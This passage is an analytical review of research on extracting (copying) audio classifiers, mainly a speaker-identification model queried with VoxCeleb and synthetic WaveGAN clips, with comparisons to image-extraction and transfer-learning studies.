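Working on raw waveforms may add to the difficulty. Zhu, Cwitkowitz and Duan (2021), in *A study of the robustness of raw waveform based speaker embeddings*, trained several networks on VoxCeleb and tested them on LibriSpeech recordings that had been played through loudspeakers and re-recorded in noisy rooms. On VoxCeleb, waveform and spectrogram networks did about equally well. On the re-recorded speech, the waveform networks had equal error rates of 8.4% to 8.6%, against 7.1% for a spectrogram network with the same later layers. This modest gap mostly disappeared with better-designed filters. The choice of waveforms therefore seems unlikely to explain most of a 21-point loss.

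### Two runs with unmodified VoxCeleb clips

The loss of 20 to 30 percentage points comes from two versions of the same experiment. In one, the surrogate trained for 40 epochs and reached 64.80%, 29.5 points below the victim. In the other, it trained for 80 epochs and reached 73.45%, 20.9 points below. Both runs used VoxCeleb against the same kind of victim, so the range doesn't reflect different degrees of mismatch.

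The two runs differ in dataset size as well as training length. The paper lists 138,361 VoxCeleb clips for the shorter run and 92,607 for the longer one. It calls the first set the full dataset, although the corpus has 153,516 clips. An appendix gives the size of the training split as 96,607, which is probably a typo, because the three splits add up to the corpus total only with 92,607.

Coverage is harder to reconcile, because it was 73.2% in the run with more clips and 85.5% in the run with fewer. If both runs used the same victim and the larger set included the smaller one, extra clips could not have reduced the number of speakers it named. The victims may have differed, or the answers may have depended on which second of each clip the victim received, since the network takes about one second of audio and VoxCeleb clips average 8.2 seconds. Either way, one can't attribute the gain of 8.65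 points to longer training alone.

The 73.45% figure is the better one to use because Afonja and colleagues also trained the matched surrogate for 80 epochs. With 27,562 test clips, chance variation in the choice of clips is only about half a percentage point either way. Variation between training runs could be larger, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

The matched surrogate also sets a high standard for comparison, because its queries were the exact clips that the victim had trained on. A copier with fresh recordings of the same readers might have done a little worse. Accuracy also depended on the number of queries, falling to 38.78% with only 19,160 VoxCeleb clips.

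### Altering the clips before sending them

Afonja and colleagues also tried altering the VoxCeleb clips before sending them to the victim model, as attackers often do when copying image classifiers. They included pure noise as a baseline.

| Queries | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified VoxCeleb | 64.80% |
| Volume changed by up to 20%, every clip | 69.02% |
| Volume changed by up to 20%, half the clips | 68.12% |
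| Volume changed by up to 50%, half the clips | 65.21% |
| Pitch shifted, half the clips | 59.61% |
| Pitch shifted, every clip | 38.82% |
| Mixtures of two clips | 0.00% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00% |

Amplification helped by up to 4.2 points. Afonja and colleagues conjecture that it makes certain features more useful, without saying which. It may help because audiobooks and YouTube videos could differ in loudness, and a waveform network doesn't automatically ignore volume. But then a wider range of volumes should help more, and the 50% setting gained only 0.4 points, within the test set's margin of error. A volume change of 20% is less than two decibels, which a listener would barely notice. Without repeated runs, the gain could partly be luck.

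Pitch shifting every clip reduced accuracy about as much as throwing away 86% of the unmodified clips. The shifts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one semitone, so about two thirds of them changed each frequency by less than 6%. Afonja and colleagues suggest that these changes destroy the semantic content of the speech, such as the pronunciation of a word. This is not very convincing, because a word shifted by a semitone is still intelligible and identifying a speaker doesn't require recognizing the word.

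Two other explanations seem more plausible. Pitch-shifting software leaves small distortions in the waveform, and a network that works on raw samples may be sensitive to them. The victim model may also have assigned the shifted voices to fewer speakers. Coverage for each kind of altered query would help test the second explanation, but the paper gives it only for unmodified and synthetic clips.

The two scores of 0.00% are odd because random guessing among 1,251 speakers would give 0.08%. That is about 22 correct answers on this test set, whereas a score that rounds to 0.00% allows at most one. Even a surrogate that always named the same speaker would normally get all of that speaker's test clips right. The scores suggest a fault in training or scoring, unless the paper rounded these two entries more coarsely than the rest.

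The poor result for noise is less surprising. Afonja and colleagues included noise because other researchers had copied language models using meaningless strings of words. To them it sounded like flowing water, and they attribute the result to the lack of anything resembling a voice. The victim model may well have assigned nearly all of the noise to the same few speakers. Truong and colleagues did copy a digit classifier with random inputs, as described earlier, but that classifier had ten classes instead of 1,251. The explanation for noise does not fit mixed clips well, because a recording of two people talking at once still contains plenty of voice.

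### Copying in the other direction

In an appendix, Afonja and colleagues exchange the two corpora. The victim now identifies celebrities from VoxCeleb and the copier queries it with audiobooks.

| | LibriSpeech victim | VoxCeleb victim |
|---|---|---|
| Victim accuracy | 94.33% | 64.89% |
| Surrogate, victim's own training data | 94.31% | 63.14% |
| Surrogate, the other corpus | 73.45% | 51.57% |
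| Retained accuracy, the other corpus | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Coverage, the other corpus | 85.5% | 99.12% |

The loss is smaller, at 13.3 percentage points instead of 20.9, but this victim was less accurate to begin with, and the fraction of the victim's accuracy retained is almost identical. Relative to the matched surrogates, the fractions are 0.78 and 0.82, so the reverse copy looks slightly better.

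This victim was weak. Nagrani and colleagues' original network identified the same 1,251 celebrities with 80.5% accuracy, even though its test clips came from videos kept out of training. That network was far larger and used the whole clip, while a version that worked on three-second pieces scored 72.4%. One second of speech gives very little information about who is speaking. In Shangguan and colleagues' VoxCeleb tests, the average equal error rate was 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds.

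The similar retained accuracies are also less informative when the victim is weak. The bounds given earlier put the main surrogate's fidelity between 68% and 79%, but the reverse surrogate's could be anywhere from 16% to 87%. The reverse surrogate could be reproducing most of the victim's mistakes or making different ones.

The networks in *TidyVoice* coped better going from YouTube to read speech than the other way, but each extraction experiment involves a shift in both directions. In the main experiment, the victim, trained on audiobooks, labels YouTube queries, and the surrogate, trained on those queries, is tested on audiobooks. The reverse experiment swaps the two corpora. This may be part of why the retained accuracies are so close, though with one architecture and one pair of corpora, it may equally be a coincidence.

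In the reverse experiment, the victim assigned audiobook recordings to all but 11 of its 1,251 celebrity classes, yet the surrogate still scored 11.6 points below the one trained on the victim's own data. The 11 missing celebrities can account for at most about one of those points if all the celebrities are about equally common in the test set, so something else about the mismatch must cause the rest.

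### What counts as failure

A proxy dataset used in this simple way does far better than guessing, although Afonja and colleagues write that it "fails". A surrogate with 73.45% accuracy identifies the right reader for about 20,200 of the 27,562 test clips, where guessing would get 22. The surrogate never trained on recordings of these readers. Someone with only VoxCeleb and no access to the victim could not learn who the readers are, so essentially all of that accuracy comes from the victim's outputs.

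The verdict of failure makes more sense if the copier wants to replace the victim. The victim gets 5.67% of clips wrong and the surrogate 26.55%, nearly five times as many. Few customers would accept that, and a retained accuracy of 0.78 understates the difference. However, the synthetic queries that Afonja and colleagues present as a success reached 84.90% accuracy at best, with an error rate still 2.7 times the victim's. They set no threshold between failure and success, and both results fall between a useless copy and an equal one.

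Their stated concern is biometric authentication, where average accuracy matters less than it would for a commercial product. Someone studying how a system recognises a particular person needs a surrogate that is faithful for that person. The paper gives no accuracy for individual speakers, so the 73% average could mean that the surrogate is moderately reliable for everyone, or excellent for most speakers and useless for the rest.

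## Coverage, volume and layers: why the speaker surrogate falls short

Replacing the victim's own recordings with VoxCeleb changes the speakers and the recording conditions, and reduces the number of different speaker labels the victim outputs. Afonja and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which of these changes makes extraction less effective. They conclude that coverage is essential and that some of what a speaker classifier learns is specific to its own speakers. Their results show that coverage matters, but volume mattered more in the runs that separate the two, and the evidence for speaker-specific features has other possible explanations.

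### Three sets of 19,160 clips

In the cleanest comparison, which holds volume constant, Afonja and colleagues trained three surrogates for 40 epochs on 19,160 clips each. The first set came from the victim's training data and included all the audiobook readers, with about 15 clips per reader. The second came from the same data but included only 200 readers, with about 96 clips each. The third was a subset of VoxCeleb. The table also includes a surrogate trained for 40 epochs on the larger VoxCeleb set.

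| Queries | Volume | Coverage | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, all readers | 19,160 | 98.3% | 80.06% |
| LibriSpeech, 200 readers | 19,160 | 49.3% | 37.58% |
| VoxCeleb, subset | 19,160 | 54.0% | 38.78% |
| VoxCeleb, larger set | 138,361 | 73.2% | 64.80% |

In-distribution audio from a few speakers did as badly as out-of-distribution audio. The victim had trained on the 200 readers' clips, so unfamiliar microphones or rooms can't explain the 37.58%. Using fewer readers from the same source lowered the score by 42 points, while switching from the 200 readers to celebrities, at similar coverage, didn't lower it at all. This suggests that VoxCeleb falls short as a proxy dataset mainly because the victim predicts too few of its speaker labels on it, and less because of how the recordings sound.

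However, two sets of labels with similar coverage could be poor for different reasons. The 200 readers in the subset make up 16% of the victim's list, yet its predictions covered 49.3% of the list, or about 617 speakers. It must therefore have misattributed clips to at least 417 readers outside the subset. At its usual error rate, it would make a little over 1,000 mistakes on 19,160 clips, an average of fewer than three for each of those 417 readers. With VoxCeleb, the predictions may be spread quite differently across the roughly 676 speakers covered.

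The design also lacks a set of VoxCeleb clips with high coverage, which would show how much the mismatch hurts the surrogate when nearly every speaker is named. The closest evidence is the reverse experiment, where the surrogate did much worse than the matched one despite almost complete coverage, so the mismatch probably lowers performance independently of coverage.

These runs don't isolate the effect of volume either. Going from 19,160 VoxCeleb clips to 138,361 raised accuracy by 26 points, but it also raised coverage from 54.0% to 73.2%.

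### Synthetic queries and caps

Afonja and colleagues could vary the number of clips more freely with synthetic speech. They used WaveGAN, which trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into a one-second waveform, and the other learns to distinguish the generated waveforms from real recordings. They trained one generator on VoxCeleb and, for comparison, another on LibriSpeech, and needed no outputs from the victim model for either. Generators that produce more natural speech were too slow for the number of clips they needed.

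With 300,000 clips from the VoxCeleb generator, the surrogate reached 76.89% accuracy, against 73.45% for the best run on real VoxCeleb clips, even though coverage was much lower (63.7% against 85.5%). The generator had learned from only the first second of each recording, which may be one reason for the lower coverage. The 3.4-point lead is weak evidence that the synthetic clips were better, because the synthetic run also lasted 100 epochs instead of 80, but it is stronger evidence that coverage alone doesn't determine accuracy.

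The LibriSpeech generator gave 81.76% at 79.7% coverage, with the same volume and number of epochs. A mismatched source therefore lowered the result by only 4.9 points with synthetic clips, compared with 20.9 points with real recordings. The drop was smaller partly because the matched generator's clips already produced a surrogate 12.6 points worse than the one trained on the recordings it had learned from.

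Afonja and colleagues report that generating more clips eventually made the surrogate worse, though they don't give figures. They attribute this to skew, because the victim assigned most clips to the same few speakers. They therefore capped the number of clips they kept for each speaker and discarded the rest after the victim had labelled them. Some caps were fixed at 500 or 1,000 clips. Others were one or ten times the number of clips the speaker had in the victim's training data, which a real attacker would be unlikely to know.

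| Clips generated | Cap per speaker | Clips kept | Coverage | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | victim's own count | 37,563 | 64.2% | 39.84% |
| 300,000 | 500 | 96,076 | 64.2% | 65.31% |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 137,449 | 64.5% | 72.79% |
| 300,000 | ten times victim's count | 143,395 | 64.5% | 76.27% |
| 3 million | victim's own count | 60,607 | 78.3% | 57.82% |
| 3 million | 500 | 164,077 | 78.3% | 80.42% |
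| 3 million | 1,000 | 222,593 | 77.9% | 84.90% |
| 3 million | ten times victim's count | 231,270 | 77.9% | 84.12% |

The best result was 84.90%. The abstract gives 84.41% for 3 million queries, which matches none of the detailed results. The fixed caps did about as well as the proportional ones, so the copier gained little from knowing how many clips each speaker had.

### Volume at constant coverage

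A cap never removes a speaker entirely, so changing it alters volume but barely affects coverage. At about 64% coverage, increasing the volume from 37,563 to 143,395 clips raised accuracy from 39.84% to 76.27%. At about 78% coverage, increasing it from 60,607 to 222,593 clips raised accuracy by 27 percentage points.

The effect of coverage at constant volume is harder to isolate, because no two runs kept the same number of clips. With 60,607 clips and 78.3% coverage, the surrogate scored 57.82%. Interpolating between the two smallest runs at 64% coverage gives about 50% to 53% for that volume, so the extra 14 points of coverage may have added five to eight points of accuracy. Among the larger runs, the one with 164,077 clips and 78.3% coverage scored only 4.2 points higher than the one with 143,395 clips and 64.5% coverage, and the small difference in volume may explain some of that gap.

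In these results, volume had a larger effect than coverage, at least over the ranges tested. Afonja and colleagues acknowledge that volume can make up for coverage, but they still present coverage as the key to extraction. The equal-volume runs seem to support them because they compare nearly complete speaker coverage with half coverage, a much larger difference than in the synthetic runs, which compare 64% with 78%.

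Longer training may explain part of the volume effect. All eight capped runs lasted 80 epochs, and an epoch over 143,395 clips contains nearly four times as many training steps as one over 37,563. The surrogates with the fewest clips may have stopped too early. Training every surrogate for the same number of steps would separate the effect of volume from that of training length. The three sets of 19,160 clips each don't have this problem, since their surrogates all trained for the same number of epochs.

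Adding more clips also stops helping at some point. The surrogate trained on all 300,000 clips, with no cap and for 100 epochs, beat the one trained on 143,395 clips from a similar batch by only 0.6 points, so more than half the clips added almost nothing.

Even 84.90% is a low score for 222,593 clips. The surrogate trained on 19,160 recordings of all the readers reached 80.06% in half as many epochs. The copier needed 164,077 synthetic clips to match it, over eight times as many. Some of this advantage comes from higher coverage (98.3% versus 78.3%), but an in-distribution recording probably also provides more information about the victim than a synthetic imitation of someone who isn't one of the readers.

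### How unevenly the answers fell

The number of clips kept under a per-speaker cap limits how evenly the victim's answers can have been spread across speakers. Afonja and colleagues started with 300,000 clips and kept 137,449 under a cap of 1,000 per speaker, so at most 137 speakers can have reached the cap. The victim had assigned all 162,551 discarded clips to those speakers, so at least 54% of its answers went to no more than 11% of the speakers.

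The same calculation for 3 million clips gives a more extreme result. At most 222 speakers can have reached the cap, and all 2,777,407 discarded clips were assigned to them. So at least 93% of the answers went to no more than 18% of the speakers. If the answers had been spread evenly, each speaker would have had about 2,400, and the cap would have left 1.25 million clips instead of 222,593. Generating ten times as many clips added only about 170 new speakers.

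This kind of skew also occurs in face recognition. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, sent 20,000 synthetic faces to a face recogniser with 8,631 identities. It assigned no faces to 65.9% of the identities, whereas an even random spread would have left about 10% empty. Only 9% of the identities received five or more faces. Doubling the number of faces barely reduced the share of empty identities, and most of the extra faces went to identities that already had many. The face generator and the recogniser had learned from different collections of faces, just as the VoxCeleb generator and the speaker victim had learned from different voices.

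Skew helps explain why coverage is such a poor guide, since a single clip is enough to count a speaker as covered. A better measure would be the share of speakers with, say, 20 or more clips, or the entropy of the victim's answers, which is highest when the answers are spread evenly across speakers. Afonja and colleagues plot the number of clips per speaker for the larger caps, but they relate accuracy only to coverage and volume.

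### Surrogates that beat the coverage ceiling

With hard labels, a surrogate's accuracy can't exceed coverage if all speakers are equally common in the test set. Every surrogate trained on real recordings in these experiments stayed within this limit, but both uncapped synthetic runs and six of the eight capped ones exceeded it. The largest excess was 13 points, in the run with 300,000 uncapped VoxCeleb-style clips.

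Unequal class sizes could raise the ceiling. The victim never predicted about 454 speakers in that run, and if they had few test clips, missing them would lower the surrogate's score only slightly. Even if the surrogate made no mistakes on the other speakers, reaching 76.89% with hard labels would require the missing speakers to average at most 14 test clips each while the others averaged nearly 27.

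LibriSpeech isn't that unbalanced. *Librispeech* explains that the corpus limits each reader in the training portions to 25 minutes of speech to avoid large differences between readers. The exceptions are 80 readers from the development and test portions, who have about eight minutes each. By the counts in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, these 80 have about 67 clips each, against 113 for the other readers. If all 80 were among the missing speakers, the ceiling would rise only from 63.7% to about 65.5%. The other readers average roughly 23.5 minutes, so close to the limit that few of them can have much less speech than the rest. Unequal classes therefore explain only a point or two of the 13.

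Soft labels, to which the ceiling doesn't apply, are a much more likely explanation. The run with 200 readers also supports this. Its 19,160 clips are 23% of the victim's training set, and since the test set has the readers in the same proportions, those 200 people should account for about 23% of the test clips. But the surrogate got 37.58% right, so at least 4,000 of its correct answers must have been for readers who weren't in its training recordings and whom the victim had named at most a few times by mistake. Hard labels seem unlikely to have taught it that much.

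How much soft labels reveal depends on their temperature. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small network to memorise 30% of the sums in arithmetic modulo 113, where each of the 113 possible results is a class. They trained students on the network's soft labels for only some of the memorised sums. At a temperature of 10, a student with enough examples got all the withheld sums right, even though it did no better than its teacher on sums the teacher had not memorised. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher.

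Afonja and colleagues don't state a temperature. At the usual value of 1, a confident victim's soft labels would give the surrogate little more information than hard ones. But the victim may be much less confident about odd synthetic voices than about clear recordings of its own readers. It would then spread its probability over more speakers, which might explain why the synthetic runs exceeded the ceiling and the real ones didn't. Reporting the victim's average confidence on each kind of query would be enough to check this.

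If the surrogates did train on soft labels, a victim that returned only names might have been much harder to copy with the same clips.

### Synthetic queries in the reverse direction

The advantage of synthetic clips disappears in the reverse experiment, with the celebrity classifier as the victim and audiobooks as the copier's data.

| Queries | Volume | Coverage | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
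| LibriSpeech recordings | 83,170 | 99.12% | 51.57% |
| Synthetic, generator trained on LibriSpeech | 300,000 | 81.9% | 29.88% |
| Same generator, best capped run from 3 million | 230,838 | 93.2% | 34.50% |
| Synthetic, generator trained on VoxCeleb | 300,000 | 88.4% | 47.99% |

The capped synthetic set had nearly three times the volume of the real one and over 93% coverage, but the surrogate trained on it was 17 points less accurate. In the main direction, a surrogate with lower coverage and a similar volume reached 84%. Coverage and volume don't predict these results, either separately or together. Even output from the generator trained on the victim's own corpus did worse than real recordings of other people.

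Afonja and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the victim's weakness or the nature of the data. Both explanations are plausible. A victim that misidentifies a third of its own test clips probably makes erratic predictions on imperfect synthetic ones. LibriSpeech is also more uniform than a corpus of YouTube interviews, so a generator trained on it may produce a narrower range of voices.

The reported volumes for this experiment look doubtful. At seven of the eight caps, the number of clips kept is within half a percent of the number in the main direction, even though the victim, generator and coverage all differ. The eighth cap, 500, is listed as keeping more clips than a cap of 1,000. That entry repeats the volume listed for the larger batch, so it is probably a copying error. The close agreement elsewhere may mean that some volumes in one direction belong to the other, which would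 also affect the skew estimates above. The uncapped runs don't depend on these figures, and they show the same reversal, with synthetic clips beating real ones by 3 points in one direction and losing by 22 in the other.

### Giving the surrogate part of the victim

Afonja and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty came from particular layers of the network. A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the output of the one before. They copied the weights of a trained network into the first layers of the surrogate, then trained the surrogate on the victim's answers to VoxCeleb as before. They repeated this with one layer copied, then two, and so on up to the last layer before the class probabilities. The copied weights came from networks trained on all of LibriSpeech, parts of it, or VoxCeleb.

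The first layer produced a sharp gain in accuracy whatever its source. After that, accuracy kept improving, with two more sharp gains, when the weights came from the full LibriSpeech data, but levelled off when they came from any other source. Afonja and colleagues infer that the first layer is general and that the later ones depend on the task, which here means the particular speakers.

The continued rise in accuracy is weak evidence about whether the features are specific. The description of the method suggests that the layers given to the surrogate keep the victim's weights. If so, a surrogate that receives nearly all the layers is nearly the same model as the victim, and its accuracy has to approach 94% whether or not the features are specific.

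The levelling off is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. Later layers trained on VoxCeleb may be useless for recognising audiobook readers, or they may be useful but redundant, because the surrogate trains on VoxCeleb clips anyway and can learn similar features. The result for weights from parts of LibriSpeech is harder to explain, since those weights came from the right kind of recording and still brought no gain after the first layer. This fits the result for 200 readers, where the right kind of recording didn't help either.

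The gain from the first layer is a little puzzling. If that layer is general enough to be learned from any speech, the surrogate should have been able to learn it from over 100,000 VoxCeleb clips without help. The victim's answers, which are all wrong names, may be poor training material for a first layer. Or good starting weights may just speed up training, which could matter a lot in a short run.

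Research on images supports the second possibility. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained them on pictures cut into blocks and shuffled. When the blocks were single pixels, no shapes remained for the old features to detect, but the old weights still made training much faster than random weights did. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this to low-level statistics, such as the typical range of pixel values. A first layer trained on any speech could likewise provide the surrogate with filters suited to the range of amplitudes in speech. One could test this by training the surrogates until they stop improving and checking whether the gain remains.

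### Controls from image research

Researchers had earlier used the same method on images, with controls that the audio experiment lacks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. It then copied the first layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy clearly fell from layer four upwards.

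In their most useful control, they copied a network's lower layers, reset the upper ones and retrained on the same classes as before. The copied features already suited the task, but accuracy still fell when they kept the first three to six layers, and it fell most with four or five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while training together, and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore that arrangement. In the middle of the network, this caused more of the drop in accuracy than the specificity of the features did. Specificity dominated only in layers six and seven.

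A similar breakdown could have flattened the curves in the audio experiment. Ruling this out would require training a second network on the full LibriSpeech data, starting from different random weights. If its later layers helped as much as the victim's own, the gain would come from features suited to the readers. If they helped much less, the gain would come from having the victim's exact weights.

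It also matters whether the copied layers can change during training. When Yosinski and colleagues let them change, the losses disappeared, and the networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained from scratch. Afonja and colleagues write that the surrogate starts from the given weights and learns the rest, which leaves it unclear whether the given layers stay fixed.

To compare speaker recognition with image classification, Afonja and colleagues copied a victim trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. They queried it with photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects and animals. The surrogate's accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of layers it received, and it hardly mattered whether those layers had been trained on digits or on CIFAR-100. They conclude that image features transfer between tasks, but that speaker features beyond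 the first layer don't.

The two experiments differ too much to support that conclusion. The image victim has 10 classes instead of 1,251, a far deeper network and another training procedure, and digits may be too easy a target to show the effect of a mismatch. A recogniser of 1,251 faces would have been a fairer comparison with one of 1,251 voices. Yosinski and colleagues' results also count against a simple contrast between image and speaker classifiers. The later layers of their image network were specific to their task too, and transfer was worse between man-made and natural objects than between random halves of the classes, so specific later layers seem to be normal in both kinds of classifier.

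### What the filters respond to

Afonja and colleagues supported their account by visualising what individual filters respond to. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted it to make a given filter respond as strongly as possible. For first-layer filters, this produced simple sounds, often a single band of frequencies. Fourth-layer filters responded to broader and more complicated patterns. The researchers also fed pure tones to one first-layer filter, which responded strongly at one frequency and slightly at harmonically related ones. In their view, the deeper layers combine such bands into a description of each speaker's characteristic frequencies.

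The first half of this account is consistent with *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, which examined a standard network trained to recognise speakers from waveforms.

This 2018 paper reports that the network's filters concentrated on the lower part of the spectrum, where much of the information about a voice lies, but some had noisy responses with no clear band. Filters restricted to clean bands were better at picking out the region around 500 Hz, the average first resonance of English vowels. Such features describe human voices in general, so it makes sense that they carry over from interviews to audiobooks.

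For the later layers, Afonja and colleagues tried to match each filter in a network trained on LibriSpeech with one in a network trained on VoxCeleb. They summarised the sound each filter responded to most strongly as its energy in ten mel bands, then paired the filters with the most similar summaries. The matching did not work well in the fourth and fifth layers, and they attribute this to task-dependent features. But ten numbers may be too few to describe a complicated pattern that changes over time, so the matching could fail in later layers even if the filters were equivalent.

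The comparison also needs a baseline, because networks trained on identical data can look just as different. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks from random weights on the same chest X-rays and compared their features using a standard similarity index, on which identical features score 1. The similarity was below 0.01 in the early and middle layers and 0.04 in the last.

Networks with different filters may still compute similar features. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. The combination worked nearly perfectly when both networks were trained on the same faces. It also worked well when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on faces, especially at the lower layers. Joining a LibriSpeech network to a VoxCeleb network the same way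 would test whether their later features are interchangeable, which comparing individual filters can't do.

### Whether deep speaker features are really specific

Speaker verification provides the strongest evidence that deep speaker features can be useful for people outside the training data. A verification system has to compare voices it was not trained on, and it usually does so with the output of a network's later layers. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) reports an equal error rate of 3.95% on the original VoxCeleb test for its best network, which was trained on the newer, larger VoxCeleb2 corpus. The network could not have done this if its later layers had described only the training speakers. Both corpora consist of YouTube speech, though, so the result shows transfer to new people but not to new recording conditions.

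The amount of training data matters too. With the same architecture, training on the larger corpus instead of VoxCeleb reduced the error from 7.8% to 5.94%. The LibriSpeech victim had 1,251 speakers and a small network, so its features may be less general than those of a modern system.

The victim's training objective may have increased its dependence on particular speakers. *On deep speaker embeddings for text-independent speaker recognition* (2018) compared ordinary softmax training, which only rewards a high probability for the right speaker, with a version that also requires a margin between speakers. The ordinary version generalised poorly to new speakers, while the margin-based version did comparatively well. The victim appears to be an ordinary softmax classifier, so its dependence on particular speakers could come from its training as much as from the nature of sound. A margin-trained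 victim of the same size might be easier to copy using voices from outside its training set.

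## Other audio models: results that support and limit the finding

Afonja and colleagues tested a single task and don't claim that their results apply to other kinds of audio, such as musical genres or urban sounds. They suspect that audio models are harder to copy because no large, well-labelled collection covers speech, music and environmental sound together, so a copier has no equivalent of ImageNet for queries. Work on other audio models suggests that a copier can succeed with much less data. In one experiment, a single five-minute recording was enough to produce a surrogate with 84% accuracy on a list of 100 speakers.

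### Fifty thousand snippets of one recording

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, studied how much a network can learn from pieces of a single photograph when a trained model labels them, and then tried the same with sound. They cut 50,000 random two-second snippets from the soundtrack of a five-minute YouTube video, so each moment of the recording appears in over 300 snippets on average. They altered each snippet with one of 14 effects chosen at random, such as background noise, reverberation, a pitch shift or a change of speed. The surrogate started from random weights and learned only from the victim's soft labels for these snippets.

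Asano and Saeed copied four victim models using two videos, a BBC news report on climate change and one about eleven Germanic languages. They call the recordings A and B without saying which is which. B is probably the languages video, because they list that video second and credit B's better results to a wide variety of sounds.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Surrogate, victim's own data | Surrogate, recording A (news) | Surrogate, recording B (languages) |
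|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic sounds (MUSAN) | 3 | 98.76% | 96.78% | 89.85% | 96.28% |
| Language spoken (Voxforge) | 6 | 91.13% | 89.04% | 72.85% | 78.47% |
| Keywords (Speech Commands) | 12 | 95.15% | 94.86% | 82.90% | 84.19% |
| Speakers (LibriSpeech) | 100 | 99.89% | 99.54% | 78.67% | 84.12% |

With three classes, the better recording did almost as well as the victim's own data, but it fell short by nearly 11 points on languages and keywords and by 15.4 points on speakers. Random guessing among 100 speakers is 1% accurate, and the audiobook readers are presumably not in the video, so nearly all of the surrogate's ability to identify them came from the victim's outputs. The victim's accuracy is almost perfect, so by the bounds given earlier, the surrogate's fidelity is also about 84%.

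Asano and Saeed present these results as a surprising success, while Afonja and colleagues describe copying with VoxCeleb as a failure, but the accuracy figures are closer than those descriptions imply. Compared with a surrogate trained on the victim's own data, the one-recording surrogate lost 15.4 points and the VoxCeleb surrogate lost 20.9. Their retained accuracies are 0.84 and 0.78. The one-recording surrogate looks worse when judged by errors, because it makes over 140 times as many as its victim, while the VoxCeleb surrogate makes nearly five times as many as its own victim.

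The figure of 50,000 snippets understates the number of queries. At each training step, the surrogate receives a random one-second piece of a snippet blended with another piece (MixUp), and the victim must label the blend. Every epoch therefore takes about 50,000 new answers. Asano and Saeed don't give the number of epochs for audio, but their small image experiments ran for 1,000, which would mean 50 million answers. The speaker study never used more than 3 million synthetic clips. The one-recording method probably needs many queries, so a limit on the number of answers could still stop it.

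### Which recording or picture works best

The languages recording beat the news recording on all four tasks, by 6.4 points on generic sounds, 5.6 on languages, 5.5 on speakers and 1.3 on keywords. This fits the idea that diverse queries help, since a video about eleven languages probably has more voices than a news report. But the number of languages can't be the whole reason, because the largest gain was on generic sounds, a task that doesn't involve language. With only two recordings to compare, background music or sound quality could also explain the difference.

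Asano and Saeed tested the choice of source much more thoroughly with pictures. They trained surrogates on altered crops of a single picture to copy CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Source picture | Accuracy, 10 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Hubble telescope image | 88.18% | 39.68% |
| Bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
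| City street | 93.13% | 64.85% |
| Jungle animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

Pictures dense with objects worked best. Across 23 further pictures, accuracy rose roughly with JPEG file size, a crude measure of detail. The relationship is loose, though, as the 7.2-megabyte Hubble image did far worse than the 267-kilobyte image of animals.

Variety alone isn't enough. Noise is the least predictable kind of picture and would rank highest by a measure such as entropy, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, surrogates trained on a noise picture stayed at 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing. Those trained on the city street picture reached 52.2% after the same 30 epochs. Using new random noise at every step did no better than the single noise picture. An equal blend of noise and city crops gave 22.3% after 50 epochs, against 56.8% for city crops alone. Asano and Saeed conclude that the surrogate needs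 structure from a real image more than it needs variability.

Noise also did worse as the number of classes grew, from 69.3% with ten classes to 19.5% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. The ImageNet experiment used larger images and different networks, so the number of classes isn't the only difference. Still, the trend fits the earlier explanation for why noise failed against the classifier with 1,251 speakers.

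One comparison in the paper resembles extraction with an ordinary proxy dataset. A larger surrogate reached 78.06% accuracy on the 100-class task when trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training photographs, and 76.29% when trained on the CIFAR-10 ones. Replacing the original data with photographs of other things therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, though Asano and Saeed call the two collections remarkably similar. Training on the single picture of animals gave 73.80%, slightly more than training on 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

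### Hard labels, rare classes and look-alikes

The surrogates in these experiments trained on soft labels at a temperature of 8, which gives small probabilities more weight. Asano and Saeed also trained surrogates on hard labels, meaning only the victim's top class. Accuracy fell from 93.32% to 91.89% with ten classes, from 68.69% to 60.75% with 100, and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. They didn't test hard labels on audio, but if the loss grows with the number of classes there too, a surrogate trained on hard labels would be much less accurate at identifying over a thousand speakers.

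Asano and Saeed also counted how often each ImageNet class was the victim's top prediction during one epoch, and found no relationship with the surrogate's accuracy on that class. They take this as a sign that the surrogate learned mostly from the smaller probabilities. The result is evidence against treating coverage as essential whenever the victim returns soft labels. The audio experiments don't report coverage, so it's unknown how many of the 100 speakers were ever the victim's top prediction.

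The surrogate had more trouble with classes that look alike. Nine of the ten ImageNet classes on which it fell furthest behind the victim, by 20 to 34 points, were dog breeds. Asano and Saeed suggest that one picture lacks the patterns needed to tell the breeds apart. Telling speakers apart is more like telling dog breeds apart than sorting a mixed list of objects, since voices are all the same kind of sound and differ in the details. This may partly explain why the speaker task had the largest loss of the four audio tasks, and why the surrogate in the speaker study lost so much even with far more recordings.

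### Why the same alterations seem to help and hurt

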